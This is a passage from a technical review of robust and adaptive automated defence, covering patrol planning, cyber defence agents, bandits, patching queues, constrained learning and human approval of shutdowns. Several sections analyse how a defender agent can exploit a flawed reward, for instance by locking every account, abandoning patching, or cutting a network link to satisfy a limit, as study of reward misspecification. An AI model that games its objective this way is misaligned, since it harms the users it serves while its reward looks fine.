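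Chang and White (2019), in *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, allow for about the widest possible range of attacker behaviour. Their defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, what it has observed or whether it is rational, and assumes at every step that it will do whatever is worst for the defence. In their example, the manager of a liquid-egg plant can guard one of three tanks at a time against someone who wants to contaminate the product. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the worst-case plan beat constant protection of the most vulnerable tank when the attacker did its worst. It scored higher still when the attacker acted at random. These results are reassuring, but they show little about how much performance is lost by being cautious, because the simulation didn't include a manager who had planned for a random attacker.

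Planning against a smaller set of behaviours requires some knowledge of the attacker. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) trains a generative model on poaching records, then plans patrols against every pattern of behaviour within a certain statistical distance of the model's prediction. Someone must choose this distance. At zero, the plan relies entirely on the prediction, and larger distances make it more cautious.

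### How MIRROR searches for the largest regret

Regret is awkward to compute because J*(z) requires the best policy for every possible attacker, and each of those takes a training run. MIRROR, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues built for the Ugandan park, avoids most of this work by treating the problem as a game. The defender plays against an imaginary opponent called nature, which sets the unknown parameters of the poachers' behaviour. Here these are the attractiveness of each square, known only to lie within an interval. Nature's payoff is the defender's regret. The algorithm starts with a few simple patrol policies and one random setting of the parameters, and repeats four steps:

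1. Solve the restricted game that contains only the policies and parameter settings found so far. The solution is a pair of mixtures, one for each side, from which neither would gain by departing.
2. Train a new patrol policy against nature's mixture.
3. Search for the parameters that cause the defender's mixture the most regret, and train an alternative policy that does well under them.
4. Add the new policies and parameters to the game.

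In the example above, the algorithm might start with the river policy and local hunters. Step 2 finds nothing better than the river policy. Step 3 finds the gang, with a regret of 10, and also finds the fence policy. The restricted game now has two policies and two kinds of poacher, and its solution is to patrol the river with probability 0.8. Neither side can improve on that, so the algorithm stops.

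Step 2 can use the ordinary reward because J*(z) does not depend on what the defender does. A policy that maximises average reward against nature's mixture therefore also minimises average regret against it. Step 3 is harder because every change to the parameters changes the best policy. Xu and colleagues train both in one neural network, sometimes updating the policy, sometimes the parameters and sometimes both.

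A policy trained for one setting sometimes lost, in that same setting, to a policy trained for another. MIRROR therefore varies nature's parameters slightly, trains extra policies on the variations and adds them all to the restricted game. A bad policy does little harm because the game's solution gives it no weight.

Xu and colleagues tested MIRROR in a simulator based on the Ugandan records, with 25 to 100 squares of one square kilometre each. The standard test had 25 squares, five periods and enough effort to patrol five squares fully in each period. Each square's attractiveness could lie anywhere in an interval of width 3, which makes the odds of an attack about 20 times higher at one end than at the other. They compared MIRROR with four baselines: random patrols, the best policy for the middle of every interval, a method that trains against an adversary who minimises reward, and a variant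 whose adversary maximises regret. Over 30 trials MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, and its lead grew as the planning period got longer. Planning took hours, which is acceptable for patrols that change once a month.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Xu and colleagues measured maximum regret on the table of policies and parameters produced in training, with the baselines included. MIRROR looks for the mixture that minimises regret on such a table, so it had a built-in advantage, and the size of its lead is more informative than its first place. The standard test also sets the deterrence coefficient β at −5, while the values fitted to the park's data lie between −0.04 and −0.31. The two may use different scales for patrol effort, but taken at face value, −5 means that a full patrol cuts the odds of an attack in the next period by 99 per cent. MIRROR still came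 first when Xu and colleagues tried other strengths of deterrence.

Xu and colleagues prove that MIRROR stops after finitely many rounds, with a largest regret within a chosen margin of the lowest possible. The theorem requires either finitely many strategies or a continuous game, such as the park model, in which both sides choose from closed and bounded sets and small changes in strategy cause small changes in payoff. The theorem also requires steps 2 and 3 to find exact best responses. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, and Xu and colleagues stopped after at most ten rounds, so the theorem supports the algorithm's design but does not cover the runs they report.

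### A defender that prepared for too much

*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) found that training against a stronger attacker can produce a weaker defender. The experiments used the Yawning Titan simulator, with random networks of 50 machines, false alerts, and a ransomware attacker that won once it controlled more than 80 per cent of the network. The "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker that could see only its own machines and their neighbours, while the "pessimistic" defender trained against one that could see everything the defender saw. The attacker and defender learned at the same time, using PPO, for 3,000 episodes.

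In tests of 500 episodes, the optimistic defender did better on average across the different attackers. Each defender did relatively well against the kind of attacker it had trained with, and both did well against a scripted attacker that neither had met. Their habits differed:

| Action | Optimistic defender | Pessimistic defender |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a machine | 33.4% | 41.9% |
| Make a machine safe | 41.3% | 38.8% |
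| Reduce a machine's vulnerability | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Scan | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Do nothing | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Restoring is the most expensive of these. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic defender overreacts to false alerts because it learned to expect an opponent that needs an aggressive response.

Some of this shortfall probably comes from the training. A true maximin policy does at least as well as any other against the worst attacker in the set. The pessimistic defender's rewards fell once its attacker had learned to win, and they never recovered. The defender learned to limit its losses rather than to win, perhaps because it won too rarely to learn how, and training for up to 10,000 episodes made it worse. The 500 test episodes measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

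### Attackers who usually choose well

Instead of assuming the worst, a defender can assume that attackers make mistakes. Under *quantal response*, an attacker chooses better targets more often but not always. The probability that it attacks target j is

P(j) = exp(λUⱼ) / Σ exp(λUₖ)

where Uⱼ is its expected payoff from target j, the sum runs over all targets, and λ measures how reliably it picks the best one. If two targets are worth 2 points and 1 point, the attacker picks the better one half the time when λ is 0, 73 per cent of the time when λ is 1, and 99 per cent when λ is 5.

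The assumption matters most when targets are tied. In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, the standard solution guards A 75 per cent of the time and assumes that the attacker breaks the resulting tie by picking A. The defender then loses 0.25 on average, but would lose 0.75 if the attacker picked B. A quantal attacker splits evenly between tied targets whatever the value of λ, so the defender loses 0.5. If λ is 2, the best reply is to guard A about 63 per cent of the time, which lowers the loss to 0.44. Against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour, however, this change would raise the loss from 0.25 to 0.37.

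In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) call this insurance against a wrong model of the attacker and test it on decoy placement in networks with real software flaws. On their main network of 16 machines, the standard plan left five machines tied. The defender's predicted score under that plan was −76.92 points, but its actual score against quantal attackers was about −77.45. Under a plan that assumed a λ of 2, the defender scored between −77.15 and −77.36.

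They then let the assumed and the true λ differ, testing six values of each in four versions of the game, and the quantal plan did better in all 144 comparisons. On the main network its advantage was 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1 per cent. The gains of 46 to 175 per cent in the paper's abstract come from a separate sweep of 25 payoff settings, each with its own scale. The benefit can still be large when the tied machines differ more in value to the defender. With an older scoring system for the same flaws, the standard plan's predicted payoff was −63, but its actual payoff was about −80.

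The plan also did well against most attackers whose mistakes follow some other pattern. With λ fixed at 2, it beat the standard plan against 12 of 18 attackers and effectively tied with it against two. It did worse than the standard plan against the other four, which concentrate on a single best target, but only by 0.12 to 0.24 points.

Rahman and colleagues also tried maximin over the six values of λ. Its worst score was −77.37, about the same as the −77.36 for the plan that assumed a λ of 2. (An exact maximin plan would have done at least as well, but theirs used a smoothed approximation.) Surprisingly, a less rational attacker could do more harm than a perfectly rational one. On a network of eight machines, the defender's best possible score was −51.19 against an attacker with a λ of 0.5 and −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker. The two sides value the machines differently, so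 an attacker's mistake can also hurt the defender, and a set that contains only perfectly rational attackers can leave out the worst case.

### Training against a population

Training the two sides in turn, each against the other's latest policy, can cycle endlessly. Suppose a patrol can guard only one of two gates each night. If it guards the north gate, the poachers learn to use the south gate. The retrained patrol then guards the south gate, and the poachers return to the north. A patrol that chose its gate by coin toss would catch half the poachers on average, whatever they did, but alternating training never produces that policy. Training both sides at once is no safer. Galinkin and colleagues did so despite the known risk that agents settle on poor policies when their opponents keep changing.

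*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) deal with the circling by keeping every policy. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes how each round estimates the payoffs for every pair of attacker and defender policies, finds an equilibrium mixture for each side, trains a new best response to each mixture, and adds both responses to the collection. MIRROR is a version of PSRO in which nature replaces the attacker. In the two-gate example, the collection would soon contain both patrols, and the equilibrium would be the coin toss.

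In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. *Exploitability* measures how far a pair of mixtures is from that point:

exploitability = the larger of the two gains that the defender and the attacker could make by switching

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a defender's mixture with zero exploitability is also a maximin policy. Even an attacker who knows the mixture cannot push the defender's average score any lower. Lanier and colleagues study games that are not zero-sum, where zero exploitability guarantees only that an attacker cannot improve its own payoff by switching strategies. An attacker that ignores its own payoff may still do more damage to the defender.

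Limited search weakens the guarantee further. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that the loop reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact, but finding an exact one is intractable in a large network. In *CyGym* (2025), a player can act on any subset of the devices, so a network of fifty devices gives the player about 10¹⁵ subsets to choose from at each time step. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes that the number of policies is finite, as the proof requires, but far too large to search.

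Programs therefore rely on reinforcement learning to find good replies. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) trains a defender to decide which security alerts to investigate, and stops the loop when neither side's new policy improves on its current mixture. The players may then have reached an equilibrium, or training may have missed a good attack, as it did when Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker on the CAGE 2 reward.

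Payoffs are also uncertain because they are estimated by simulation. Thirty policies on each side make 900 pairs, and each pair needs many simulated episodes. Under the standard bound, if no estimate is wrong by more than τ, neither side can gain more than 2τ by departing from the estimated equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the opponent's mixture uses that policy. On three test games, it was four to six times tighter. Their algorithm runs the simulator mainly for the pairs that affect the equilibrium and predicts the payoffs for the rest. This saves a great deal of simulation, but the bound covers only policies already in the collection, so it does not cover a new attacker.

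### A robust policy for the wrong objective

All these methods take the reward as given. Suppose the company whose reward leaves out the half point of harm for each locked-out user now prepares for two attackers, one much more capable than the other.

| Policy | Reward, weak attacker | Reward, strong attacker | True objective, weak | True objective, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock nothing | −6 | −30 | −6 | −30 |
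| Lock suspicious accounts | −1 | −9 | −3 | −11 |
| Lock everything | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

Locking everything has the best worst case and no regret against either attacker. Population training would also favour it, because no attacker can lower its reward. Adding the stronger attacker makes this mistake more attractive, because it raises the reward advantage of locking everything over locking suspicious accounts from 1 point to 9.

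Minimax regret can help with goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns the wrong aim from a correct reward. Suppose the intruder enters through the same machine in 999 training episodes out of 1,000. If the loss in each episode is between 0 and 1, a defender that protects only that machine loses at most 0.001 on average, and ordinary training may never correct it. Its regret in the remaining episode could be close to 1, so an adversary that selects episodes with high regret would keep choosing that case.

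*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can observe which environment it is in, and its largest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then its average score is within ε of the best possible for any mix of environments in the set. In one experiment, a simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, which was nearly always in the top left corner of the maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that favour high-regret mazes prevented this with 1 per cent of such mazes, and some with less. In a harder task with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

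The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual cases. Searching for high regret would not expose the company's mistake, because the policy of locking everything has zero regret.

### Putting the reward in the set

The company could instead treat the harm of a lockout as uncertain, at w points for each honest user locked out, with w anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Against the weak attacker, the worst case is then −100 for locking every account, −6 for locking none, and −3 for locking suspicious ones. Locking suspicious accounts is now the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret. The company doesn't need to know w accurately, because this policy is best for any w between about 0.005 and 1.25.

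If the range of weights is too wide, both rules favour locking nothing. Maximin does so once the company allows for values of w above 1.25, because even four mistaken lockouts might then be worse than the hijackings. Minimax regret does so only when the range extends beyond 2.75. Widening the range won't account for honest users if nobody thought to consider them.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, avoid having to list the possible terms. They start from a reference policy, such as current practice, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations that this policy encounters. The set contains every reward function that fits this description, and training maximises the worst result over the set. Liu and colleagues solve the inner problem exactly, which gives a guaranteed improvement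 over the reference policy of at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

in standard deviations of the true reward. Here g is the gain in the proxy, also in standard deviations, and D measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.6. A cautious policy with a g of 1 and a D of 1.25 has a guaranteed gain of 0.2. A bolder policy doubles the proxy gain to 2, but if D rises to 13 the guarantee falls to −1.2, and the true result may be worse than current practice.

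Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks without an attacker: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a toy gardening task and the fine-tuning of a language model. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out a political cost that counted heavily in the true reward. The method had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and stayed competitive on the true reward. The result on the true reward is more informative, because the method was trained to do well in that worst case. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when the list of features was right, but did less well when the true reward depended on a feature missing from training.

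The value of r had to be chosen without knowing the true correlation, and the values that gave the best worst-case results ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that MIRROR could also handle uncertain rewards, but in their experiments only the poachers' behaviour was uncertain.

Liu and colleagues' method relies on a reference policy, which both helps and limits a defender. If the company's staff have never locked all 200 accounts, nothing in their records limits how bad that might be, so the method avoids it even though nobody wrote down a penalty for lockouts. For the same reason, a defender trained this way will tend to avoid any other untried response, even when a new kind of attack calls for one.

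## Adapting in service under budgets and hard limits

Robust planning sets the policy before the attacker arrives. A defender can instead keep learning in service by trying its options on the real network or reserve and shifting effort towards those that yield more reward. Unlike a pre-trained agent, this defender needs a reward that operators can compute outside a simulator, and it loses real machines or animals when it makes mistakes.

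Most of the theory uses the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each round the learner picks one of K options, such as a site to patrol, and sees the reward for that option only. Let μₜ(a) be the expected reward of option a in round t, and aₜ the option the learner picks. Over T rounds,

static regret = max Σ μₜ(a) − Σ μₜ(aₜ)

dynamic regret = Σ max μₜ(a) − Σ μₜ(aₜ)

where each maximum runs over the options. Static regret compares the learner with the best single option in hindsight, and dynamic regret compares it with the best option in every round. (Minimax regret, by contrast, compares possible attackers before any of them appears.) Suppose poachers use a reserve's north gate for 50 nights and then its south gate for 50. A patrol that always guards the north gate catches them 50 times. No fixed choice does better, so its static regret is zero, but its dynamic regret is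 50.

How low dynamic regret can go depends on how much the world changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure this by adding up, from each round to the next, the largest change in any option's expected reward. If that total is at most V and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best achievable worst-case regret is of the order of

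(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

up to a factor logarithmic in K. With ten sites, 1,000 days and a V of 1, this comes to about 215, ignoring constant factors. With a V of 100 it reaches 1,000, which is as bad as failing every day. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* makes the general point: *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) proves that when variation grows in proportion to time, regret must do so too.

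The bound also assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the sequence of expected rewards, so it covers poachers who follow the antelope but not those who respond to where the rangers patrol.

### Forgetting on purpose

The simplest way to cope with change is to throw away everything learned every D rounds and start again. An ordinary bandit algorithm loses about √(KD) in a block of D rounds, so T/D blocks lose about T√(K/D). Meanwhile conditions drift within the blocks, which costs up to about DV in total. Short blocks waste effort on relearning and long ones rely on old evidence. The two losses balance when

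D = K^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

and this gives the regret bound above. In the ten-site example the defender should restart about every 215 days if V is 1, and every 54 days if V is 8.

A *sliding window* drops old observations one by one. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse a learner that averages only over its most recent rounds, and another that discounts observations by age. According to *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021), the right window length follows the same formula as D, and the learner must store every observation inside the window. With either restarts or a window, the learner needs some idea of V but doesn't need to know when a change happened.

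With *change detection*, an agent restarts learning only after it finds evidence of a change. This suits threats that change rarely and abruptly. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) gives the corresponding bound as √(LT), where L is one more than the number of changes and T is the number of rounds. With one change in 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 45.

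Gerogiannis and colleagues also examined MASTER, a change detector that can wrap around many learning algorithms and works without knowledge of how much the environment changes. Its theoretical guarantee is of the best possible order, but they proved that its two tests for change cannot trigger before 1.24 billion steps, which is nearly 200 years for a network defender that acts every five seconds. Until then, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. In their bandit simulations, methods built on standard statistical tests for abrupt changes did consistently better.

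Full decision processes are harder again, because actions affect later states. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) restarts an ordinary learning algorithm and bounds its regret by a term of order

(SAV)^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. When V is unknown, the bound gains a further term that grows as T^(3/4). CAGE 2 has about 1.6 million combinations of access levels and 145 actions. With 100-step episodes, a V of 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first term alone exceeds T until about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps. The guarantee is real but of no use to that defender, which in any case can't see the state.

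### What watchfulness costs when nothing has changed

In the ten-site example, when the world never changes, a defender that restarts every 54 days has a regret of about 430 over 1,000 days, compared with about 100 for an algorithm that never forgets.

An agent that does not guard against change can lose more than one that does. Garivier and Moulines prove that any policy whose regret grows only logarithmically in a stable world must have regret of at least the order of T/log T over T rounds when abrupt changes occur. For 10,000 rounds, T/log T is more than 1,000. Such a policy does well in a stable world because it almost never revisits inferior sites, but this also makes it slow to notice when one of them becomes the best.

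Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out the exchange exactly for a simple case. One of n neglected options may improve at an unknown time and become better than the current choice by g. Rewards have no noise, so a single check reveals the change. Suppose the defender is willing to lose r points on checks if nothing ever changes. Each check costs about g, so it can afford r/g of them, and each option gets one about every gnT/r rounds. A change then goes unnoticed for about that long, at a cost of g per round. Zhang proves that the best possible regret after a change is of the order of

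min[gT, g√(nT) + g²nT / (r + gn)]

With nine neglected sites, a g of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the figures are:

| Points the defender will spend on checks | Regret if a site improves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 |
| 10 | about 1,700 |
| 50 | about 560 |
| 150 | about 300 |

The first few checks are by far the most valuable. An operator who sees 50 points a year spent on scans that find nothing may want to cut them, and in a stable year the accounts would show a gain from doing so. Better sensors don't remove the problem, since every observation in this example is already perfect.

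### Learning where to patrol

LIZARD, the patrol algorithm with a bonus for seldom-tried places, has to learn quickly because a park cannot lose animals for years while it experiments. At each step, the defender divides a budget B, measured in units such as ranger-hours or teams, among N squares, choosing one of a few permitted levels of effort for each. With 100 squares and ten levels, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, including those that exceed the budget. LIZARD keeps a separate estimate for each pair of square and level, so it has only 1,000 estimates to learn.

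The method then shares evidence between squares. Xu and colleagues assume that squares with similar terrain and animal density have similar rewards, and that more effort in a square never lowers its reward. Data from a well-explored square therefore cap the optimistic estimates for similar squares. An integer programme picks the plan with the highest total estimate within the budget.

The test of LIZARD used a simulation based on patrol records from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. In the table, 0 means doing no better than a fixed plan based on past records, and 100 means matching the best possible fixed plan. CUCB is an older algorithm that also tracks squares separately but does not share evidence between them. Five hundred steps represent a year and a half.

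| Squares and teams | LIZARD, 200 steps | LIZARD, 500 steps | CUCB, 200 steps | CUCB, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 squares, 1 team | 79.5 | 93.1 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| 25 squares, 5 teams | 61.4 | 70.6 | 49.5 | 68.3 |
| 100 squares, 5 teams | 74.7 | 82.7 | 25.5 | 50.9 |
| 100 squares, 10 teams | 56.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49.4 |

Sharing evidence helps most when there are many squares and little time. With 25 squares and five teams, CUCB nearly catches up with the evidence-sharing method by the end.

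LIZARD's guarantee bounds static regret, its total shortfall against one fixed patrol plan. For a version that gradually refines its effort levels, regret over T patrols grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per patrol halves when the number of patrols increases eightfold. The rewards in the simulations never change. If poachers move in response to patrols, as they seem to in Uganda, LIZARD would also need a window or restarts.

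### Revising a model of the attacker

A bandit algorithm learns which actions yield high rewards without modelling why. A defender can instead keep several hypotheses about the attacker and the network, update their probabilities as alerts arrive, and plan against the one it currently believes. In 2017 many organisations mistook the NotPetya malware for ordinary ransomware and responded accordingly, although its purpose was destruction. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to motivate Conjectural Online Learning (COL).

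COL's defender sees alerts and decides at each step whether to intervene. It first uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of its hypotheses, favoring those that better predicted the latest alert. It then draws a hypothesis according to these probabilities, simulates a few steps ahead assuming that hypothesis is true, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. In the main model, leaving s servers compromised costs s^p per step, where p ≥ 1. Recovering servers costs q if there was no intruder and less if there was.

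Hammar and colleagues used a replica of a 64-server network to estimate how alerts behave, and ran most of the tests in simulation. The defender settled on the right hypothesis in 5 steps when choosing between two about how far ahead the attacker plans, and in 18 steps when choosing between two about the number of legitimate clients. Convergence took about 7 minutes of computing in the easiest case and more than three hours with the largest set of hypotheses. When the number of clients changed at every step, the defender's beliefs never settled, and the convergence theorem does not cover that case.

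Another test ran on the replica itself, where the meaning of alerts changed at step 50:

| Alert | Client, before | Attacker, before | Client, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium alert is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from a client, and afterwards the ratio is reversed. A fixed rule that blocks medium alerts therefore goes from blocking mostly attackers to blocking mostly clients. COL adapted to the change and ranked in the top two of three methods both at letting clients through and at stopping the attacker. Each of two fixed settings of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, did well on only one of these.

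The test was easy for COL because its two hypotheses exactly matched the conditions before and after the change. If none of the hypotheses is correct, the theory predicts that beliefs will concentrate on whichever one fits the observations best, which can still be a poor guide to action. An attacker who shapes those observations can also choose which hypothesis the defender settles on. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) similarly depends on inference, since it plans recovery based on the sequence of attacks it infers during the incident. COL also does not revise the cost function. If q assigns too low a cost to an hour without service, the defender will keep underestimating that cost, however accurate its beliefs about the attacker are.

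### A queue of software flaws

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, apply learning to the allocation of patching effort. They treat an organisation's open flaws as a queue. If N(t) is the number of open flaws, then

N(t+1) = max[0, N(t) + new(t) − patched(t) − exploited(t)]

Each flaw is the subject of a race. The defender would need a time D_d to patch it and the attacker a time D_l to exploit it, and it leaves the queue at whichever comes first. The defender chooses a patching rate μ(t), which can never exceed a budget b, and tries to minimise the expected sum of

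C(N(t)) + μ(t) + g(|μ(t) − μ(t−1)|)

The first term is the cost of exposure, the second the cost of patching, and the third the cost of changing the rate, for instance by moving engineers between teams.

The learning algorithm is a form of Q-learning. It keeps a table that estimates how good each patching rate is for each queue length, and updates it after every step. It adds a bonus of c√(H³/k) to a choice it has made k times, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The defender chooses patching rates using a second copy of the table. After an initial period, the algorithm copies the new values into this second table only at increasingly long intervals, so the defender's policy changes less and less often.

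Yun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret over T episodes grows no faster than

√(H³C̄⁴bT)

up to logarithmic factors, where C̄ is the largest exposure cost in one step. The benchmark is one fixed policy that knows all the parameters, so this is static regret. Their own analysis divides the recorded data into ten periods with different behaviour, which the theorem does not cover. It also requires T to be at least of the order of H⁶C̄²b². With ten steps per episode H⁶ is already a million, and the experiments ran for 10,000 and 64,395 episodes.

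The switching cost is defined differently in the objective and the algorithm. In the objective it applies whenever the patching rate changes from one step to the next, but in the algorithm it applies only when the rule changes between episodes. A fixed rule that sends engineers home when the queue falls below ten and recalls them when it rises above ten would therefore incur no switching cost in the algorithm, however often they came and went.

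In simulation, the learned policy cut successful exploits by up to 55 per cent compared with a constant patching rate. The other main result uses ARVO, which records more than 4,400 flaws in open-source software from December 2016 to May 2024. Here, b is the maximum number of patches per six-minute step.

| Policy | Average open flaws | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded patching | 219.9 | |
| Learned, b = 0.5 | 59.4 | 73% |
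| Learned, b = 1 | 13.0 | 94% |
| Learned, b = 2 | 1.2 | 99% |

Yun and colleagues say the reduction of over 90 per cent needs no larger maintenance budget, because they matched the total number of patches. But that total is a poor measure of capacity, since nearly every flaw needs one patch under any policy. A b of 1 allows ten patches an hour, while flaws in the record arrive about once every 15 hours. At that arrival rate, cutting the average number of open flaws from 219.9 to 13.0 shortens the time each stays open from about 134 days to about 8. The agent can achieve this in the simulator by raising a rate, whereas a real project has to find someone who understands the code.

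In a fairer comparison, Yun and colleagues estimated the recorded patching capacity in each of the ten periods and let the agent distribute the same total differently over time. In a representative run, the average queue fell from 267.5 to 146.6 (45 per cent). That is still a large gain from better timing alone, though the comparison assumes that an organisation can save engineers' hours from one year and use them in another.

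### When an exploit shortens the queue

A flaw leaves the queue when it is either patched or exploited. If ten flaws arrive each week, the queue stays level whether the defender patches eight and attackers exploit two, or the defender patches two and attackers exploit eight. Performance measured by queue length alone would therefore improve when attackers exploit unpatched flaws sooner.

The paper's objective handles this indirectly. Yun and colleagues describe C(N(t)) as a penalty for successful exploits in proportion to the number of open flaws, reasoning that more open flaws give attackers more opportunities. It does not count exploits. The proxy works as long as each open flaw carries a constant risk, because a shorter queue then means fewer exploits.

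It can fail when attackers speed up. Suppose ten flaws arrive each week and the defender can patch up to eight. The defender loses 1 point for each patch and 0.15 points a week for each open flaw. In a steady state, attackers exploit whatever the defender does not patch, and the queue of open flaws settles at the length that produces that many exploits.

| Weekly chance that attackers exploit an open flaw | Patches a week | Open flaws | Exploits a week | Cost in the objective |
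|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | 0 | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 | 10 | 7.5 |

The objective favours patching against the slower attacker but giving up against the faster one, because attackers now clear the queue without any penalty to the defender. Retraining on the same objective would move the defender from patching (first row) to giving up (last row), so the reward no longer fits the threat. A penalty of more than 1 point per exploit would favour patching in both cases.

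The paper's examples show the same weakness. When the defence rate drops from a middle setting (50 per cent of arrivals in the text, 25 per cent in the figure) to 10 per cent, the average queue rises only from 52.1 to 57.4 on a normalised scale, while breaches rise from 69.7 to 84.2 per unit of time. When AI speeds up discovery, attacks and patching fourfold, the distribution of queue lengths does not change, but exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24. The experiment on recorded data can't test whether the learned policy would prevent exploits, because ARVO records none.

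### A price or a limit

The budget b is a limit on each action: the agent simply has no option to patch faster. Organisations also want limits on consequences, such as four hours of downtime a month. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps these out of the reward. If J_R(π) is the expected reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost in downtime, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

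The usual way to solve it is through the *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit back into a price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − d]

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current penalty weight λ and adjusting λ. It raises λ if downtime exceeds d and lowers it, though never below zero, if downtime is below d. The designer therefore sets the downtime limit d and training finds λ, whereas with an ordinary penalty the designer sets λ and accepts whatever downtime follows.

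A hard limit is better than a penalty when people know how much harm they can tolerate but not how many points to subtract for it. Suppose the company whose reward omitted its 200 users adds a penalty of 0.02 points for each honest user locked out. This is enough against the weak attacker, because locking suspicious accounts scores −1.08 and locking everything scores −4. Against the strong attacker, the same policies score −9.08 and −4, so the defender locks everyone out. A hard limit of ten lockouts a day would prevent this against either attacker, even if nobody knew that each lockout really does half a point of harm.

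But the Lagrangian form limits only an average. If the company allows an average of ten lockouts a day against the weak attacker, the policy with the highest reward locks suspicious accounts on most days and every account on about 3 per cent of days. This policy meets the limit exactly but scores −5.97 a day on the true objective, almost as bad as never locking anything. Training sets the penalty at about 0.005 points per lockout, a hundredth of the true harm, so the loose limit brings back the underweighting of lockouts that it was supposed to avoid.

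Even a hard limit can be misspecified. A limit that allows nine lockouts does nothing to discourage the first nine, so the agent will lock out nine people for a negligible gain unless the reward also penalizes lockouts. The limit may also count the wrong thing. An agent with a limit on locked accounts could cut the network link and leave every account technically open. The limit also applies in emergencies. If locking everyone out for a day would do 100 points of harm but stop ransomware that would do 500, the limit leaves the company 400 points worse off.

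### Blocked actions and human approval

*Action masking* sets the probability of certain actions to zero before the agent chooses. Hicks and colleagues recommend it for actions that are impossible in the current state, because trying them wastes training time. The same mechanism can block actions that are possible but forbidden, even when the reward favours them.

A mask covers only the cases its designers listed. Hicks and colleagues also stress that real actions take time and overlap, which makes the list harder to write. Rebuilding either of two backup servers may be harmless, but a mask that checks each request separately could allow both to be rebuilt at once. The mask must therefore account for actions already in progress.

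Limits can also apply to the number of interventions. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) studies a defender with a fixed number of defensive actions, which it must take in order from least to most disruptive. An early action might drop traffic that triggers certain alerts, and the last blocks all outside access, for customers as well as attackers. The reward accounts for this disruption less well than the ordering does. The penalty for a needless action and the bonus for acting during a real intrusion are both largest for the final block. The episode then ends, so the defender receives no later penalty for the customers who have lost service.

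Hammar and Stadler suggest that such a policy could also decide when to alert a human operator. Whether requiring the operator's approval for a shutdown helps depends on how often the agent is wrong and how fast the damage grows. Suppose a needless shutdown does 40 points of damage, a real intruder does 2 points a minute, and the operator takes ten minutes to decide. Requiring approval prevents 40 points of damage on every false alarm and adds 20 on every real intrusion, so it reduces average damage if more than a third of requests are false alarms. If the operator also gets one decision in ten wrong, and refusing a justified request results in 100 points of extra damage in all, the threshold rises to about 44 per cent.

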